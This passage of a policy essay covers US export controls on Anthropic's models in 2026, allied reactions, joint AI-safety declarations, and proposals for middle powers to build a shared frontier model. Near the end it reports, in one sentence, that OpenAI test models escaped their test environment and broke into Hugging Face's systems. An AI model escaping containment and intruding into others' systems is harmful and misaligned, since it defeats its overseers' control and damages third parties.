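Four days after the order, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology, and said the country couldn't rely only on its partners' goodwill. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the order showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too heavily on particular models. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said Washington was treating Europe as an enemy (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). The European Commission responded more mildly, saying the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

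Aura Salla, another member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were too weak. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) quotes her and disagrees, arguing that defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. But it argues that the short-term economic damage was small, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and most businesses didn't need anything better.

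European leaders met President Trump and the heads of the labs at the G7 summit in Évian that month. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion.

Washington restored access within weeks, but the episode may have done lasting damage to trust. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that the EU is moving to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that the order reinforced its fears. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that a US–British technology agreement that had promised £150 billion of investment in Britain was reportedly on hold by July.

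Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that officials wanted to shut the model down for domestic security reasons and used export controls because they worked quickly. He thinks the administration wasn't targeting allies and didn't seriously consider the effect abroad. If he is right, a treaty that required consultation would help, because somebody would have to raise the allies' interests before officials acted. It would help much less if an ally were deliberately excluded, as happened to Britain in 1946.

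### What governments signed

Governments responded with several joint statements, none of which gives anybody a share in a model.

The first was a September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. They asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when models became dangerously capable.

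The Paris Call followed on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed.

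The declaration's signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish the results that aren't sensitive, and warn each other about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration mentions the benefits of open-weight models, but it doesn't cover joint ownership or require companies to give their weights to a government.

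Only four of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan signed: Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States did not.

Britain's planned Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would seek agreement on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four principles are that people can notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also offers other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. This expertise is valuable, but the offer doesn't include the models. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes American reservations and a very tight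 timetable.

These agreements could still make a later project easier, because states that have compared test results and reported incidents to each other for a few years would know more about whom to trust. But a government can promise transparency without giving up anything it would need to build or buy its own models, so signing is weak evidence that it would join an allied project.

### What each side holds

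The United States has the leading models, the largest cloud companies and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the EU. US allies' main assets are in the chip supply chain.

| Ally | What it could contribute or withhold | Weakness in a negotiation |
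|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing advanced chips | Machines already delivered keep working |
| Taiwan | Factories that make the most advanced chips | Reliance on American military support |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Reliance on American military support |
| Japan | Chip-making materials and equipment | Reliance on American military support |
| EU | Money, customers and sites for data centres | 27 governments; slow grid connections |
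| Britain | Researchers and experience in testing models | Researchers can move; Google owns DeepMind |
| Canada, Australia, Norway | Electricity and land for data centres | Other countries can offer these too |

Allies get more bargaining power from the supply chain than from their money, but threatening to withhold supplies is dangerous. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, existing chip factories would keep running for some time, and Washington could retaliate quickly over trade or defence. ASML also makes key parts of its light sources in San Diego, which gives the American government some legal power over its exports.

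British and other foreign researchers have a less visible influence. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and AI Frontiers compared keeping it in force to telling the company to stop developing new models. The United States therefore stood to lose from maintaining the order, without any ally having to make a threat.

Allies could also host more of the labs' computing power. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster from its competitor xAI, so it needs more than it has. A lab that relied on European data centres would have a commercial reason to lobby against the next cut-off. But construction is slow. The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence*, from July 2026, reports that a new data centre waits an average of three years for a grid connection in Britain and three and a half in Germany, compared with two in the United States.

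### What the United States would gain by sharing

American companies can already sell access to allied customers. These sales bring in revenue and usage data, and Washington keeps the power to cut the customers off. An allied project has to offer the United States more than this arrangement does.

Money alone probably would not persuade the United States to share. In the invented example, suppose American companies could earn $30 billion in profit by selling the same ally ordinary access. The ally's $40 billion contribution would then leave the United States only $10 billion better off. In exchange, the United States would have to give the ally votes and shared custody, and more people would be able to leak the model. In MacAskill's plan, the other eight founders together would pay less than a third of what Anthropic alone may spend on computing power, which private investors have so far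 been willing to fund.

The United States can get many of the other contributions without sharing control. Foreign researchers move to California. The Economist suggests deals in which a country hosts data centres and a lab promises it the same models that Americans get. In 2023, under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China, and neither received a stake in American AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Economist he thought other countries would sign up to American safety rules even if Washington wrote them alone.

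If the leading state only sells its allies access to its models, it can't get them to promise not to build competing models, or to agree to slow down together when models become dangerous. A customer also has less reason than a co-owner to help enforce chip controls or to keep supplying chip-making equipment during a crisis. These benefits of co-ownership matter most to a government that fears a race. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead, and expects its allies to remain customers anyway, has little reason to accept MacAskill's terms.

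The timing makes this worse for allies, because they would contribute money and equipment at the start, while the United States would share its most valuable models later, when it might need its allies less. Leicht told Reed (2026) that middle powers should supply things that remain scarce when intelligence is cheap, such as advanced manufacturing. But the United States would then have a reason to rebuild those industries at home. Allies would be safer if they released their contributions in stages, each in exchange for a new model.

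### A project without the United States

Some researchers think the middle powers should build a frontier model themselves. Even if they never finished one, a credible plan would improve their position by raising B, the value of a country's own alternative, in the membership calculation. If B were $45 billion instead of $25 billion, a country would join the American project only if it were more than 85% confident of getting access. Washington would have to offer better terms or accept a new competitor.

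#### The Oxford-led blueprint

The *Blueprint* has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It addresses countries that have researchers, data and computers but can't stay at the frontier alone. These countries can either accept "dependency" on American or Chinese models, which a foreign government can restrict, or use AI less and accept economic and military "weakness". Downloading open-weight models wouldn't solve this, because security agencies will probably stop companies from releasing the most capable ones.

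Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling the expensive early stages of training and letting companies in each country adapt the resulting model. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster to run it will cost about $21 billion. Neither figure is a yearly budget. The figures are low compared with some industry forecasts. Dario Amodei, for example, had expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

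One reason for optimism about recruiting is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the count would include a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California, and a much-cited academic may never have trained a frontier model.

The memo leaves membership and custody open, and names no founding countries. The founders could license the models to members, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these methods. Licensing is the working assumption, perhaps with more access for members that contribute more. An agreement would also have to protect the trade secrets companies brought with them and set rules for sharing new ones. If members couldn't agree on this, they might share a model that only the lead contractor knew how to improve.

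In August, two contributors, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, updated the argument in *Access is Not Safety*. They point to newer techniques that let data centres in different countries work on one training run, so members might not need a single large site. But nobody has shown that the most promising of these techniques work at the scale of the largest models. Europe also has only about a tenth as much computing power in operation as the United States, and distributed training would not add any chips.

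#### Leicht's $500 billion plan

Leicht's *The Moonshot*, which appeared just after the June order, sets out a much larger budget of about $500 billion over four years. He says his estimates could be substantially wrong but should be of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
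| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing power and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The likely core members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join because they depend on American security guarantees. The cost, spread evenly over four years, is about 0.5% of the core members' combined annual output. This is affordable, but the project might fail.

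The participating governments would own the lab, as several European states once owned Airbus, and could sell some of the shares later. A country that left early would lose at least part of what it had put in. This penalty is a sensible way to discourage members from accepting a better offer from Washington, but it would also make cautious governments slower to join. Other countries could pay for access to somewhat weaker models without getting full votes. Leicht doesn't say whether each member would hold a copy of the weights. Members may care less about having their own copy when no single country dominates the project, but the host of the main data centre could still cut the others off.

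A small group of well-known researchers would run the lab like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it, who would stay out of technical decisions. About 3,000 other staff would come mostly from the American labs, bringing their knowledge of unpublished methods. Leicht expects hiring to stop providing this knowledge as labs compartmentalise their research and AI does more of the work.

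The project would still need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. If Washington blocked the chips, members would withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that American companies need. Nvidia would suffer and might lobby for the sales to continue. Leicht calls the arrangement a "coercion shield" and admits it is very risky. It would also use up bargaining power that could otherwise help members gain access to American models.

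### The Economist's objection and the replies

The Economist argues that any state-backed attempt to catch up "would be doomed", because OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion and a project with much less money isn't credible. It also argues that governments are bad at expensive research with uncertain results, and gives the example of Quaero, the search engine that France and Germany announced in 2005 as a rival to Google. Germany left within two years, which is the kind of defection Leicht worries about.

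The newspaper recommends that countries build data centres, become valuable customers of the American labs, and keep the ability to switch to open-weight models in an emergency. It also says that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain should protect that position and use it to bargain.

Leicht had already answered the point about money with a budget well above $100 billion. To address competence, he would let researchers run the lab while governments pay for it. Airbus shows that this arrangement can work, but the company took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a single year. An AI project would have to catch up far more quickly, with competitors that are speeding up.

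The *Blueprint* instead disputes how much money is necessary. It points to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. Leicht thinks the low figures for Chinese models are misleading, because they cover the final training run but leave out the experiments and AI agents that made it possible. His argument seems stronger, because American companies still hold nearly all the top places in the rankings. The cheaper labs are evidence that a lab can stay close behind on less money, but not that it can catch up.

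The two plans differ mainly on whether staying close behind would be worthwhile. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because even a project that fell short would leave members with data centres, datasets and skilled staff. Leicht thinks such a project would have failed at its purpose. Leicht argues that if Washington withholds the best models, a follower will be too far behind to matter, and if it doesn't, buying American models is cheaper. But the June cut-off fell between these two cases. It lasted less than three weeks, and a European model a few months behind would have been good enough for most businesses, though not for the security teams that lost access to Mythos 5.

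Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add an objection to relying on purchased access. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A customer can't change how a lab trains or contains such models, but a country that co-owned the developer would have some influence. That influence would make AI safer only if the members used it well, and it wouldn't extend to the American labs.

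Leicht doesn't expect anyone to carry out his plan. He told Reed that probably no treasury would now agree to pay its share, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. At that rate, the price had reached roughly $600 billion by December 2026. He would prefer middle powers to make themselves indispensable to the American supply chain, with a frontier project of their own as the fallback.
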